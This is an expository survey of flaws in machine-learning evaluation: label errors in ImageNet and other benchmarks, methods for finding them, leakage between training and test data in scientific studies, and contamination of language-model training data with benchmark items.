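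The last step is to flag that many items, which is two here. A common method is to pick the items whose recorded label has a probability furthest below another class's. These are photo 10 (0.06 against 0.94) and photo 6 (0.30 against 0.70). A cruder rule, flagging every photo where the classifier's top answer differs from the label, would also have flagged photo 9.

Northcutt and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the method finds all the wrong labels and no others, even when the probabilities are somewhat inaccurate. They used it to estimate that 645 pictures of missiles in ImageNet are labelled "projectile", a broader class. But the method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on an item's true class. It also misses errors that matter for rankings, because a classifier that has learned to repeat a labelling mistake gives the wrong label a high probability.

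### Errors in ten well-known test sets

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) was the first broad survey to use this method. It covered ten datasets of images, text and audio. Five Mechanical Turk workers checked each flagged item, except in the two largest datasets, where they checked only a random sample of the flagged items. An item counted as an error if fewer than three of the five thought the recorded label fitted.

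On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flagged items. Confirmed errors made up at least 3.3% of labels on average, ranging from 0.15% in MNIST to 10.1% in QuickDraw, a collection of doodles drawn on request. The rate in ImageNet was 5.8%. The checking cost $1,623 in total, a small sum for such widely used datasets.

These figures are minimums, because the workers saw only flagged items. For ImageNet, experts also reviewed about one flagged and one unflagged image per class, spending 67 seconds on each image, compared with the crowd workers' five. The experts found problems in 41% of the flagged images and 16% of the others. Since 89% of the images had no flag, Northcutt and colleagues put the true rate for ImageNet closer to 20%. But more than half of the problems in the unflagged images were pictures that showed both the recorded class and the suggested alternative. Excluding such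 pictures from the experts' figures gives an error rate of about 9%.

Correcting the labels left the ranking of 34 models largely unchanged across the whole ImageNet test set. But when the researchers looked only at the 1,428 images for which the workers had agreed on a different label, the ranking changed drastically. NASNet-large ranked first on the recorded labels and 29th on the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller network, went from last to first.

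| Network | Gave the recorded wrong label | Gave the corrected label |
|---|---|---|
| NASNet-large | 19.6% | 66.3% |
| ResNet-18 | 6.5% | 82.4% |

NASNet-large predicted the wrong label for 13 percentage points more of the mislabelled images. These images make up only 2.9% of the test set, so the difference adds just 0.4 points to its lead, which is why the overall ranking hardly changed.

Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger networks fit the annotators' systematic mistakes more closely. They also consider whether developers tuned newer designs to the recorded labels. The researchers' method of selecting images may have contributed too, since a ResNet-50 network proposed the alternative labels, which could favour networks that resemble it. Size cannot be the whole explanation, because the PyTorch library's version of ResNet-50 came second on the corrected labels and the Keras library's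 version came 28th.

The researchers removed correctly labelled images at random, raising the share of originally mislabelled ones in the test set, to see how many wrong labels it would take to change the overall ranking of the models. They report that ResNet-18 overtakes ResNet-50 on corrected labels once that share reaches about 9%. The larger networks still score higher on the recorded labels at every share, so above 9% a developer who had only those labels would choose the wrong model.

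The 9% figure seems inconsistent with the accuracies in the same paper. ResNet-18 led PyTorch's ResNet-50 by 8.7 points on the mislabelled images. If mislabelled images make up 9% of the test set, that lead offsets a deficit of only 0.9 points on the other images, and ResNet-50 is usually about six points ahead on ImageNet. The researchers report a similar reversal between VGG-11 and VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, but it depends on 18 corrected images, of which one network got 12 right and the other seven. The survey is good evidence that models differ in how often they repeat wrong labels, but weaker evidence about how many wrong labels it takes to change which model is best.

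### ReImageNet

In August 2026, after many revisions to their labelling guidelines, Volkov and colleagues published ReImageNet, a relabelling of all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set. Researchers use this set for testing because the labels of the official test set are not public.

The seven annotators drew a box around each object that a viewer notices at once and gave the box one or more of the 1,000 classes. Their software suggested boxes from an object detector and listed the 20 classes that an image-text model ranked as most likely, with example pictures of each. Annotators could ignore the suggestions, mark a box as "not sure", or record that the image showed no ImageNet class. They also tagged toys and drawings, reflections, and objects identifiable only from text in the picture. The researchers sometimes gave several annotators the same images without telling them, then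 compared the results.

The final recheck was still under way at publication. For this recheck, the annotators had suggestions from newer multimodal language models, which accept pictures as well as text. The researchers expect only minor changes from it. They acknowledge that the annotators all had a European background, that none was a wildlife expert, and that the suggestions may have influenced some decisions. A mistake in a class's definition in the shared table would also affect every image of that class.

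About 12% of the original ImageNet labels were wrong. In 8.3% of images, the labelled class is absent but another ImageNet class is present, and 3.8% of images show no ImageNet class. 33.3% of images have several valid labels, usually including the original one.

Every model that Volkov and colleagues tested scored higher with the new labels, but the gains varied widely. The table leaves out images with no ImageNet class. Its last two columns use the new labels and cover only images with a single valid label.

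| Model | Accuracy on original labels | Accuracy on new labels | Where the original label was right | Where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (multimodal language model) | 72.54% | 77.64% | 80.92% | 46.11% |
| Qwen3-VL (multimodal language model) | 70.95% | 77.04% | 78.88% | 45.71% |
| SigLIP2-g (trained on images and captions) | 86.74% | 88.99% | 94.23% | 42.60% |
| EffNetV2 (trained on ImageNet labels) | 87.07% | 88.23% | 93.79% | 36.74% |
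| EVA-02 (trained on ImageNet labels) | 91.33% | 91.38% | 96.91% | 35.58% |

Multimodal language models gained five to six points, while models trained on ImageNet labels gained at most 1.2. EVA-02 beats GPT-5.4 by 16 points on images whose original label was right, but trails it by more than 10 on images whose original label was wrong. One would expect this if models trained on ImageNet's labels also learn the annotators' habits. The mislabelled images are also difficult, since no model scored above 47% on them.

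EVA-02 still leads overall, but EffNetV2 went from 0.3 points ahead of SigLIP2-g on the original labels to 0.8 points behind it on the new ones. Part of this change comes from the more lenient scoring, which accepts any of an image's valid labels. But SigLIP2-g is also ahead on images with only one valid label, so lenient scoring is not the only reason for its lead.

ImageNet's errors also affect newer benchmarks that reuse its images or its list of classes. Volkov and colleagues estimated the number of wrong labels in six of these benchmarks without relabelling them. They took the images on which GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g gave the same answer and counted how often that answer differed from the recorded label. On ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 photographs chosen because a classifier got them wrong, the two models agreed on 3,541 images, and their answer differed from the label on 14.8% of those.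 On ImageNet images of the same classes, their shared answer differed from the new labels only 2.6% of the time, which gives an estimate of how often both models are wrong together. Subtracting this rate from 14.8% leaves about 12.2% of the 3,541 images, or 433 wrong labels, which is 5.8% of ImageNet-A.

For the other five benchmarks, the same calculation gives between 1.5% and 5.6%. The researchers call these figures lower bounds because they exclude every image on which the two models disagree. But the figures are valid lower bounds only if the two models make shared mistakes no more often on the newer benchmark than on ImageNet. That is doubtful for ImageNet-A, whose images were difficult for classifiers from the start.

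### Benchmarks built from items that models fail

When leading models approach a perfect score on a benchmark, developers often build a harder one from the items that models still get wrong. Models also fail items whose labels are wrong, so this procedure should collect mislabeled items. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) measured this effect by running 103 classifiers on the ImageNet validation images and using ReImageNet to check the labels of the images they failed.

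All 66 classifiers in his main group, which had trained on ImageNet labels, failed 1,892 images. Of those with a settled annotation, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all images. (This is slightly below ReImageNet's own 12% because Guo left out images that annotators had marked as unsure.) The share of wrong labels among the images that a developer keeps is

overall share of wrong labels × share of wrongly labelled images kept/share of all images kept

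The strict rule keeps an image only if all 66 classifiers fail on it. This leaves 3.8% of all images, including about 21% of the wrongly labelled ones and only 1.6% of the correctly labelled ones. Since 11.1% of all images have wrong labels, the share among those kept is 0.111 × 0.21/0.038, or 61%. A milder rule, which requires only a single ResNet-50 to fail, keeps a quarter of all images, and 28% of those have wrong labels. Each time a stricter rule halves the number of images kept, the share of wrong labels among them rises by a factor of about 1.4.

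Only 11% of the 1,892 images were suitable for a hard benchmark, with a correct label and a single labelled object that none of the 66 classifiers could name. The rule works much like a tool for finding label errors. When Guo instead ranked images by the classifiers' average confidence in the recorded label and took the 1,892 lowest, 58% had wrong labels.

Two relabellings other than ReImageNet support this result. Of the images that all 66 classifiers failed, 69% had wrong labels according to ReaL, an older relabelling. The share was 67% in a separate group's relabelling of ImageNet-V2, a set of new photographs collected by ImageNet's original procedure.

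Guo also examined two published benchmarks. About half of ImageNet-Hard comes from ImageNet itself, and in 32% of those images, none of the answers the benchmark accepts is correct. When only classes present in the image counted as correct, the best model's accuracy on this half rose from 64.3% to 65.3%, a difference within the margin of error. This rescoring accepted 26% of the model's answers that had been marked wrong and rejected 13% of those that had been marked correct. Models in the top ten moved by at most two places, so a benchmark with many wrong labels can still rank models in nearly the right order.

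ImageNet-A's labels were much better. One volunteer labelled 200 of its images without seeing any model's answer and reached a decision on 140, of which 10% had wrong labels, with a 95% interval of 5% to 16%. The 5.8% that Volkov and colleagues calculated is compatible with this, but it is a minimum inferred from two models' answers across the whole benchmark, while Guo's figure is an estimate from one person's reading of a small sample. The volunteer marked the other 60 images as unclear, and the rate across all 200 would be 7% if all 60 labels were right and 37% if all were wrong.

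Guo's estimate of the label error rate in ImageNet-A is no higher than the rate for ImageNet as a whole, so there is no sign that choosing images that classifiers got wrong led to a large share of wrong labels. After the classifiers had failed on the images, ImageNet-A's developers had people pick out clear images of single objects, which probably removed many errors. Guo also asked two language models to check the labels, counting a label as wrong only if both rejected it. This method caught one of the 14 wrong labels that the volunteer had found, so agreement between models can miss most of the errors in such a set.

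### Finding wrong answers in language-model benchmarks

Confident learning needs a classifier's probabilities for every class. But for benchmarks that test language models, researchers often have only a record of which models gave the expected answer to which question. Land and Bikel used such records in their audit, which flagged 874 items in seven benchmarks.

Its method, item response theory, comes from educational testing. It uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate the ability of each test-taker and several properties of each question. In the version that Land and Bikel used, the probability that a model gives the recorded answer is

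c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ rises in an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The weakest models give the recorded answer with probability c, and the strongest with probability d.

d should be close to 1 if the recorded answer is right and close to 0 if it is wrong, because the strongest models will tend to give a different answer when it is wrong. For example, on a four-option question with a = 1, b = 0 and c = 0.25, when d is 1, a weak model (ability −2) gives the recorded answer 34% of the time and a strong one (ability 2) gives it 91% of the time. When d is 0, the weak model gives it 22% of the time and the strong one 3%.

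Land and Bikel first estimated the abilities of 114 models from questions on which stronger models generally did better. They then fitted the curve to each question twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once at 0, and flagged the question if the second curve fitted better. One flagged question asks about business etiquette in Japan, and its recorded best answer includes the claim that women are expected to take the lead in meetings.

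GPT-5.4, used as the judge, classed 95% of the 200 most suspicious items as mislabelled, excluding those with no clear best answer. A much simpler rule, which counted how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the recorded answer, reached 91.5%. Most of the information therefore comes from disagreement by strong models, however it is measured. The method also needs a fairly large group of models. The share of real errors among its top 100 items fell from 98% with all 114 models to 85% with 15 and 71% with seven.

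The rate of flagged items was below 1% for school mathematics questions with numerical answers, but 32% for the hardest chat questions in RM-Bench, a test of reward models. These chat questions pair a short answer, labelled as better, with a longer, more detailed one into which the developers inserted a factual error. Sometimes the short answer leaves out so much that the longer one is still more useful.

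A mistake that strong models share looks exactly like a wrong label. The audit flagged six of 165 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that two experts besides the question's author had to answer correctly. Land and Bikel treat its recorded answers as right. On the flagged questions, weaker models seem to guess while stronger ones settle on the same plausible wrong option. GPT-5.4, which was both the judge and one of the 114 models, could make such mistakes too. Removing its answers left the ranking of suspicious items almost unchanged, but GPT-5.4 may still share errors with the remaining models. Land and Bikel recommend using the flags as a list for people to review.

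### Items with more than one defensible answer

Many of the disputed labels in these studies are true but incomplete. One ImageNet photograph labelled "computer mouse" also shows a keyboard, a desk and a mobile phone. A single object can also have two valid labels, such as "wall clock" and "analog clock". ImageNet's label usually reflects the search term used to find the picture.

When a question has several valid answers and the label records one of them, scoring that accepts only that answer is an error, even though the label is correct. It marks other correct answers as mistakes, which affects a model's score just as a wrong label would. It also favours models that have learned which valid answer the annotators tended to record, so it can reverse a ranking of models in the same way.

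When an image contains several labelled objects, developers can keep the original label and change the scoring. Volkov and colleagues accept any valid class, which makes the test easier because an image with five labelled objects has five correct answers. They also cropped the images so that each crop showed one labelled object and as much of its surroundings as possible. Accuracy on the crops was roughly 10 to 14 points lower than on full images, partly because cropping removes context that helps models recognise the object.

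Other items have no settled answer. ImageNet includes pictures of white cream on skin that could be sunscreen or body paint, and annotators can only guess from the background. In VQA v2, a benchmark of questions about pictures, ten people answered each question and the most common answer became the official one. Guo found that for 19% of the questions in a large sample, fewer than half of the ten had given the official answer. Among questions that six models all answered incorrectly, the share was 66%. Guo calls these answers disputed rather than wrong, because disagreement alone does not show that the official answer is mistaken.

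Careful relabelling does not settle every case either. For 86% of ImageNet images, ReImageNet and ReaL agree on whether the original label is right. At least one rejects the label for 9,858 images, but both reject it for only 3,008. They differ partly because ReaL's raters accepted or rejected classes that models had proposed, while ReImageNet's annotators drew boxes around every noticeable object. ImageNet's error rate therefore depends on what counts as an error. It is about 6% if only flagged labels that crowd workers rejected count, 12% if the label has to name a noticeable object, and close to 20% if a second valid label also counts as a problem.

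The safest test items are those on which separate groups of annotators agree. Guo started with the 5,735 ImageNet images that at least 50 of his 66 classifiers had misclassified, and kept the 444 that both relabellings describe as showing only the labelled class. On average, 36 other models correctly classified 22% of the 5,735 images and 44% of the 444, so the smaller set was still difficult.

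## Leakage between training and test data

Even a test set with entirely correct labels gives a misleading score if information about its answers reaches the model, or the people choosing the model, before the test. *Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues, 2012) defined leakage as the introduction of information about the target, the quantity to be predicted, that "should not be legitimately available to mine from". In practice, an input is legitimate only if it would be available when the model makes its prediction.

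Whether a variable counts as leakage depends on the model's intended use, so nobody can determine it from the data alone. A hospital that wants to predict on admission which patients have pneumonia can use their age and temperature, but not the antibiotics they will receive on the third day. Those antibiotics would be a legitimate input if the hospital used a model on day four to predict when each patient will go home.

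### How test answers reach a model

The most basic error is to have no separate test set. A model can then score 100% by memorising its training examples, as Zhang and colleagues' networks did when trained on random labels.

Leakage can also happen while developers prepare the data. They rescale columns, fill gaps and copy rare cases to balance the classes, often before they split off the test set. If they copy rare cases before the split, copies of the same case end up in both the training and test sets. Steps that use the labels are especially risky. In target encoding, developers replace a category such as a postcode with the share of positive labels in it. If only one customer lives in a postcode, that share is the customer's own label. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) compares several leakage mechanisms and uses this effect, varying how sparse the categories are to control how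 much of the label leaks.

Choosing inputs using the full dataset has a similar effect. Suppose 20 patients, half of them ill, each have 1,000 yes-or-no measurements that are as random as coin tosses. By chance, about six of the measurements will match the diagnosis in at least 16 patients. If a researcher picks those six and only then divides the patients into training and test sets, each measurement will still match at least 80% of the test diagnoses on average, but only about half of the diagnoses in new patients.

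Duplicates let a model answer from memory. If a share d of the test items have copies in the training set, and the model is right on a share a of new items, then

observed accuracy ≤ d + (1 − d)a

A model trained on copies of 37% of the test items, with 80% accuracy on new ones, can score up to 87.4% on the test (0.37 + 0.63 × 0.80). It reaches that figure only if it has memorised every copy and each copy has the same label as the matching test item.

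A single input column can leak the label. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, cite a study that predicted high blood pressure from inputs that included drugs for high blood pressure. Korkmaz (2026), in *bioLeak*, a software package for finding and preventing leakage, simulated 40 people with three measurements each, using inputs that were mostly noise. A simple model reached an AUC of 0.54 on these data, and 0.92 after he added a column with the share of each person's measurements that were labelled "case".

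AUC (short for AUROC, the measure used in the chest X-ray study) is the share of pairs of one positive and one negative example in which the model ranks the positive one higher. Two positive and three negative examples make six pairs, so a model that misorders one pair has an AUC of 5/6, or 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average.

Data from the same person or institution can also appear in both the training and test sets. If each patient has three images and a developer randomly assigns 80% of all images to the training set, about 96% of the test images will have at least one other image of the same patient in the training set (1 − 0.2²). The model can then score well by recognising the patient. *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) treats this overlap as the most relevant form of leakage for programs that recognise human activity.

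Removing shared patients does not always eliminate leakage. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) compared the training data of pathology models with four benchmarks drawn from TCGA, a public collection of tumour data. Overlap by institution was higher than overlap by case, and it remained even where removing shared cases had apparently worked.

Leakage can also occur when the training data includes dates later than those in the test data. A shop forecasting its sales for 12 June has figures only up to 11 June. If the developers split the days at random, the training set may well include 13 June, and the model can estimate sales for 12 June from the days on either side, though in live use it would have only the earlier days.

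### A taxonomy and a count

Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan sort leakage into eight types. Seven correspond to the routes above, with preprocessing and the choice of inputs counted separately. The eighth is sampling bias in the test set. They cite a study on predicting autism that left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose, and so probably overstated its accuracy. They acknowledge that earlier work did not call this leakage. It fits better with the problem of unrepresentative test data, because no information about the answers reaches the model.

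Kapoor and Narayanan searched for reviews that had found errors in scientific papers based on machine learning. The 22 reviews they found identified 294 affected papers across 17 fields, and leakage appeared in every field. Their running list at Princeton University, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, was last updated in May 2024 and covers 648 affected papers from 41 reviews in 30 fields. Much of the increase in affected papers comes from one review of legal research, which found errors in 156 of 171 papers.

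The totals also depend on what counts as an error. In their 2022 preprint, Kapoor and Narayanan counted 329 affected papers, including all 62 in a review of radiology. The running list attributes only 16 to that review.

Twenty of the 41 reviews also give the number of papers they examined, and together they found errors in 560 of 1,014 papers, or 55%. This rate can't be generalized to science as a whole, because people are more likely to review a field where they suspect trouble. But most reviewers read only the papers, not the code, so they will have missed some errors. In AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, Kapoor and Narayanan themselves suggest that the total of about 650 affected papers is a vast underestimate.

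Peer review offers limited protection against leakage. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* mentions a 2020 cancer paper in *Nature* that was cited more than 600 times before anyone found the leakage in it.

To find out how many papers with errors reached wrong conclusions, researchers have to correct each error and run the analysis again, as Kapoor and Narayanan did for one field. A count of the papers with errors doesn't show this.

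### Predicting civil war

Political scientists use data such as a country's income, poverty rate and form of government to predict where civil war will break out. For decades they used logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Several recent papers claimed far better results from more complex methods such as random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees.

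Kapoor and Narayanan found 124 papers on the subject. Twelve of them predicted civil war, tested their models on separate data and shared all their code and data. Four of the twelve contained leakage, and they were the only ones that claimed complex models beat logistic regression. All four had appeared in top-ten journals in political science or international relations.

One of the four papers filled in missing values for the training and test data together, and two wrongly reused a dataset in which the missing values were already filled in. If the procedure for filling in values uses data on whether a war broke out, the filled-in values may contain information about the outcome. The fourth paper used proxies for the outcome as inputs.

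With the leakage corrected, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In the fourth, their lead in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01. The leakage had affected logistic regression too, but the complex models could exploit it better. This explains why the errors turned up in the papers with the most striking claims, since leakage had created the advantage that made their results worth publishing.

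None of the errors was visible in the text of the papers, according to Princeton University's account of the study. Kapoor and Narayanan found them by reading the code, which is possible only when a paper's code is shared. Nine of the twelve papers also gave no measure of uncertainty when comparing models. One test set contained only 11 outbreaks of war, and a model with a reported AUC of 0.85 had a 95% interval from 0.66 to 0.95. With so few outbreaks, a test could easily miss a modest advantage for either kind of model.

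### Measuring each kind of leakage

The civil war study shows that leakage can overturn a result, but not which kinds usually matter most. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured many kinds of leakage on 2,047 tabular datasets, each with two classes to predict. The median dataset had about 1,900 rows and 18 input columns.

For each dataset, Roth ran a clean procedure and a leaky one that differed in only one way, then subtracted the clean AUC from the leaky AUC. Both procedures used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and uses each part to test a model trained on the other four. The table shows some of the average differences.

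| What the leaky version did | Datasets | Average change in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaled columns using all rows | 2,047 | 0.000 |
| Rescaled, encoded and compressed columns using all rows | 2,047 | −0.007 |
| Chose input columns using all rows, in datasets with more than one column per ten rows | 49 | +0.018 |
| Replaced categories with their average label over all rows | 1,208 | +0.021 |
| Used the test data to decide when to stop training | 2,047 | +0.008 |
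| Chose the best of ten model set-ups by test score | 2,047 | +0.040 |
| Split at random instead of by date, in datasets with real dates | 14 | +0.023 |

Rescaling data before splitting it did almost no harm, though textbooks often warn against it. None of nine preprocessing experiments raised AUC by more than 0.005, and applying three steps together to all the data slightly lowered it. An average computed from 1,900 rows barely changes when a fifth of them are left out. The effect can be much larger when a step uses the labels, as target encoding does, or when there are many columns to choose from. Using all the data to choose inputs added only 0.001 to AUC on average in datasets with fewer columns than rows, but up to 0.10 in some datasets with about as many columns as rows.

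This is compatible with the civil war study, where preprocessing errors had large effects. Roth's preprocessing experiments did not include filling in missing values, and his results for target encoding show how much harm a preprocessing step can do when it uses the labels.

### Choosing a model by its test score

The gain of 0.040 from choosing among ten set-ups means the model appears to rank four more pairs in every hundred correctly. Part of such a gain is luck. If ten models are equally good and their measured AUCs have independent errors with a standard error of 0.02, the highest score will be about 0.031 too high on average, because the best of ten draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean. This overestimate grows as more models are tried and shrinks with more test data.

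But the 0.040 also includes a real improvement, because some set-ups were better than others. Roth picked one at random in the clean procedure and searched for the best in the leaky one. To separate the two effects, he measured how much AUC rises when a researcher trains the same model with ten random seeds (the numbers that start its random choices) and reports the best run. Since the runs should be equally good, he treated this gain as luck. By this method, luck explains about 90% of the gain from choosing among set-ups in datasets of typical size, but only 10% in datasets of 10,000 rows.

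These shares are rough estimates. The gain from choosing the best of ten seeds was 0.045 in one experiment. In another, it was 0.016 for random forests and zero for logistic regression, which gives the same result with every seed. If 0.016 is the better measure of luck, the share at typical sizes would be closer to 40% than 90%.

The comparison has another weakness. When the leaky procedure had only one set-up to choose from, it should have matched the clean one on average, but its AUC was 0.021 lower. Roth attributes this to noise, but over 2,047 datasets the difference is about 25 standard errors from zero, so the two procedures must have differed in some way besides the choice of model. Measured from this lower AUC, the gain from choosing among ten set-ups would be about 0.06. The experiment is good evidence that choosing by test score inflates results on small datasets, but weaker evidence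 for the exact figure of 0.040.

### Memorised copies and hidden dates

To test the effect of duplicates, Roth copied between 5% and 30% of the test rows into the training data. The copies raised AUC more for models that are better at memorising single examples. The gain was smallest for naive Bayes and logistic regression, which summarise the data with a few numbers per input. It was larger for random forests, and larger still for nearest neighbours, which stores every training example, and for single decision trees, which keep dividing the data until they fit each example. A decision tree gained 0.011 more AUC than logistic regression when 5% of the test rows were copied, and 0.064 more when 30% were.

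Copying rare cases before splitting the data inflated scores more in small datasets. It raised AUC by 0.247 with 50 rows and by 0.069 with 2,000. SMOTE, a popular method that creates new cases by blending existing ones, inflated scores just as much.

Random splits hide leakage over time, because the clean and leaky procedures both train on data that is later than some of the test data. Roth therefore compared random splits with splits by date, keeping the training sets the same size. On 92 datasets of currency prices, where past movements should not help to predict later ones, random splits did not inflate scores. On 14 other datasets with genuine dates, random splits raised AUC by an average of 0.023, but only about eight of the 14 showed any increase. The largest effect, 0.12, came from a 20,000-row sample of credit card fraud data and shrank to 0.013 on the full 284,000 rows. Fourteen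 datasets are too few to say how large the problem usually is.

Roth also tested the usual 95% interval for a cross-validated score, which divides the spread of the five results by √5. The interval contained the score on a large separate sample only 55% of the time. The formula treats the five results as independent, although any two models share most of their training data. Leaving out the division raised coverage to about 87%.

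Roth, the study's sole author, used language models as his main tools for analysis, programming and writing. He divided the datasets into two halves and confirmed on one what he had found on the other, but nobody else has repeated the work. He also develops software to prevent several of these errors. The main experiments used no neural networks, images or text, and he introduced all the leakage himself, so accidental leakage may be larger or smaller. He used only one dataset to test what happens when rows from the same group appear in both the training and test data. He advises against relaxing the preprocessing rules for medical or time-dependent data without first checking them on such data.

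### Leakage in a standard archive

Researchers who download a ready-made benchmark also get its split into training and test data. The UCR archive is the standard benchmark for programs that classify time series, such as heart traces and records of electricity use. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (Swelam, Küken and colleagues, 2026) traced each of the archive's 128 datasets to its origin and found leakage in 41.

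In 17 datasets, at least one test series is identical to a training series. In PowerCons, where the task is to tell whether a day's electricity use comes from the warm or the cold season, 37% of the test items have copies in the training set. The worked example above uses the same share, but in PowerCons the copies hardly affect the measured accuracy. MiniRocket, a common classifier, was right on every copied item and on 99.1% of the others, or 99.4% overall.

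The effect is larger in Crop, where 16% of the test items have copies. MiniRocket was right on 99.2% of those and 72.2% of the rest, so its overall score of 76.6% is more than four points above its accuracy on new items. In 12 of the 17 datasets, copies make up less than 3% of the test set, so they cannot raise the score by more than three points. Copies can also lower the score. In ElectricDevices, some identical series have different labels, and MiniRocket was right on only 36.5% of the copied items, compared with 75.2% of the others.

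The other 24 datasets have no exact copies, but their training and test data share a source in a way that does not suit the task. The right split depends on the task. A program that recognises hand movements should work for new people, so each person's recordings should be in either the training data or the test data, not both. In one such dataset, recordings from all five people appear in both. A program that identifies a known person needs recordings of that person in both sets, but the test recordings should come from a different session. Another dataset has only one session per person, divided at random between the two sets, so a program could succeed by recognising something peculiar to that session.

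For 65 datasets, the records are too incomplete to check whether the training and test data come from separate sources. Of the remaining 22, eight contain computer-generated data, seven draw training and test data from different periods of the same process, and only seven clearly separate the sources.

The count of 17 is reliable because it comes from a script that compares values exactly, though the script would miss near-copies. The verdicts on shared sources involve more judgement. AI agents drafted and reviewed them, and had to support decisive claims with a quotation from the source. The researchers settled the cases where agents disagreed or had little confidence, so an error that all the agents made confidently could have gone unnoticed.

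### Splitting by group or date

The most direct way to prevent leakage is to make the test data differ from the training data in the same way that data in real use will. If the model will be used on new patients, all of a patient's records go in either the training set or the test set. If it will be used in new hospitals, all of a hospital's records stay together in the same way. If it will forecast, every test date comes after the training dates, and developers sometimes leave a gap between the two periods so that events spanning the boundary do not appear in both. Korkmaz's package builds splits by person, laboratory batch, study or date.

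Such a split works only if someone recorded the groups. That information is often missing, and Swelam and colleagues could not check 65 UCR datasets for lack of it. Developers can also split at the wrong level, for example by separating patients but leaving the same institutions on both sides. Even a correct split does not prevent leakage from a column that reveals the answer. Korkmaz's simulated model benefited from such a column even though each person's measurements were all on one side.

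### Keeping every step inside the training fold

Developers can avoid preprocessing leakage by using only the training data to calculate averages, work out filled-in values and choose columns, then applying the results to the test data. Pipelines in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, do this automatically for each fold, but only for the steps that a developer puts into them. A pipeline could not have helped the civil war researchers who reused data with the gaps already filled, because the leakage had happened before their analysis began.

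Choosing a model needs a similar separation. Nested cross-validation compares set-ups on inner folds made only from the training data, then tests the best one on an outer fold. With five outer folds, five inner folds and ten set-ups, this takes 250 training runs to choose the set-ups and five more to train the final models, compared with 50 for ordinary cross-validation.

The outer score is reliable only if nobody uses it to revise the method. Researchers who see a disappointing result, change the method and run everything again are selecting by test score. A research community does much the same when it reuses one public test set for years.

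### Model info sheets and automatic detectors

Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers fill in a model info sheet, a form with 21 questions. Researchers use it to argue that the test data stayed separate at every step, that each input is legitimate, and that the test set comes from the population the paper's claims cover. Most papers omit the last two arguments. Kapoor and Narayanan report that the sheets would have exposed the errors in all four civil war papers, though they already knew the errors. Answers on a sheet can be false, and readers cannot check them without the code and data. Authors and reviewers who know little about machine learning may also overlook the subtler problems.

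Roth describes a tool by Urban, Subotić and Drobnjaković that follows training and test data through an analysis's code and warns when they mix. Its precision is 93%, so about one warning in 14 is false. Precision does not measure how many leaks the tool misses, and code alone rarely shows that two rows describe the same patient.

Korkmaz's package examines the data and the fitted model. It looks for near-duplicates, links between the folds and laboratory batches, and single columns that predict the label suspiciously well. It also tests whether performance stays above chance when the labels are shuffled. Korkmaz describes the results as patterns compatible with leakage, since a column may predict the label well because it is a good medical test. To tell the difference, someone has to find out whether the hospital records that value before the prediction would be made.

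## Test material in training corpora, and tests used too often

Splitting data by patient, hospital or date prevents leakage only if someone controls both the training set and the test set, and nobody does for a large language model. Its developers collect much of the public web without any particular test in mind, and benchmark developers publish their questions, and often the answers, there. Researchers call it contamination when test questions or their solutions end up in the training data. Even developers who try to remove them will miss some, because copies appear on forums, on mirror sites and in translation. Outsiders usually cannot check for contamination, since most companies keep their training data secret.

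Programming benchmarks are especially likely to appear in training data because many take their problems from open-source projects. Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, searched The Stack v2, a public collection of code from up to September 2023, for the solutions to six sets of bug-fixing problems. The collection contained 78.9% of the fixes for SWE-bench Verified. Developers want recent code in such collections, and a recent copy of a project includes most of its past bug fixes.

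### Ways to detect contamination

The most direct check is to search the training data for long runs of words, such as 13 in a row, that also occur in a test item. A match proves that the text was in the training data, but not that the model learned anything from it. The search also misses paraphrases and translations, so finding no match proves little. Wu and colleagues therefore looked for code similar to each fix, even if the wording differed. When they allowed only exact matches, the AUC of this step fell from 0.94 to 0.69.

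When the training data is secret, researchers can look for signs of contamination in the probabilities that a model assigns to the words of a test item. They average the cross-entropy loss over the text as the model predicts each word from the words before it. Memorised texts tend to have a low loss, but so do texts that are easy to predict. Wu and colleagues tried four methods of this kind on three models whose training data is public. The AUCs for telling contaminated bug fixes from clean ones were mostly close to 0.5, which is no better than guessing. For one fix that only replaces the number 1 with a variable name, the methods gave nearly the same score to the code before and after the change. These probabilities are also not available for many commercial models.

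Another approach is to reword the questions, or write new ones of the same kind, and see whether the score falls. If a model answers a share a of new questions correctly and always gets memorised ones right, the earlier formula for duplicated test items gives the share d of old questions that it has memorised:

d = (old score − a)/(1 − a)

If a model scores 85% on the old questions and 80% on new ones, the difference of only five points implies that it has memorised 25% of the old ones, because it would otherwise have got 20% of them wrong (0.05/0.20). This assumes that the two sets are equally hard, which is difficult to ensure because rewording can make a question clearer or more confusing.

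Researchers can also compare a model's scores on questions published before and after its training cutoff. A sudden drop at the cutoff suggests memorisation, but newer questions may be harder, and companies do not always publish the cutoff. The same comparison can show whether a finding from an old benchmark holds on new problems. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) tested techniques for improving the quality of code that models write. On HumanEval+, an old and probably contaminated set of short problems, almost every technique lowered the share of problems that the two strongest models solved, in one case by 10 percentage points. On contest problems published after the models' cutoffs, no technique had a clear effect on the share solved.

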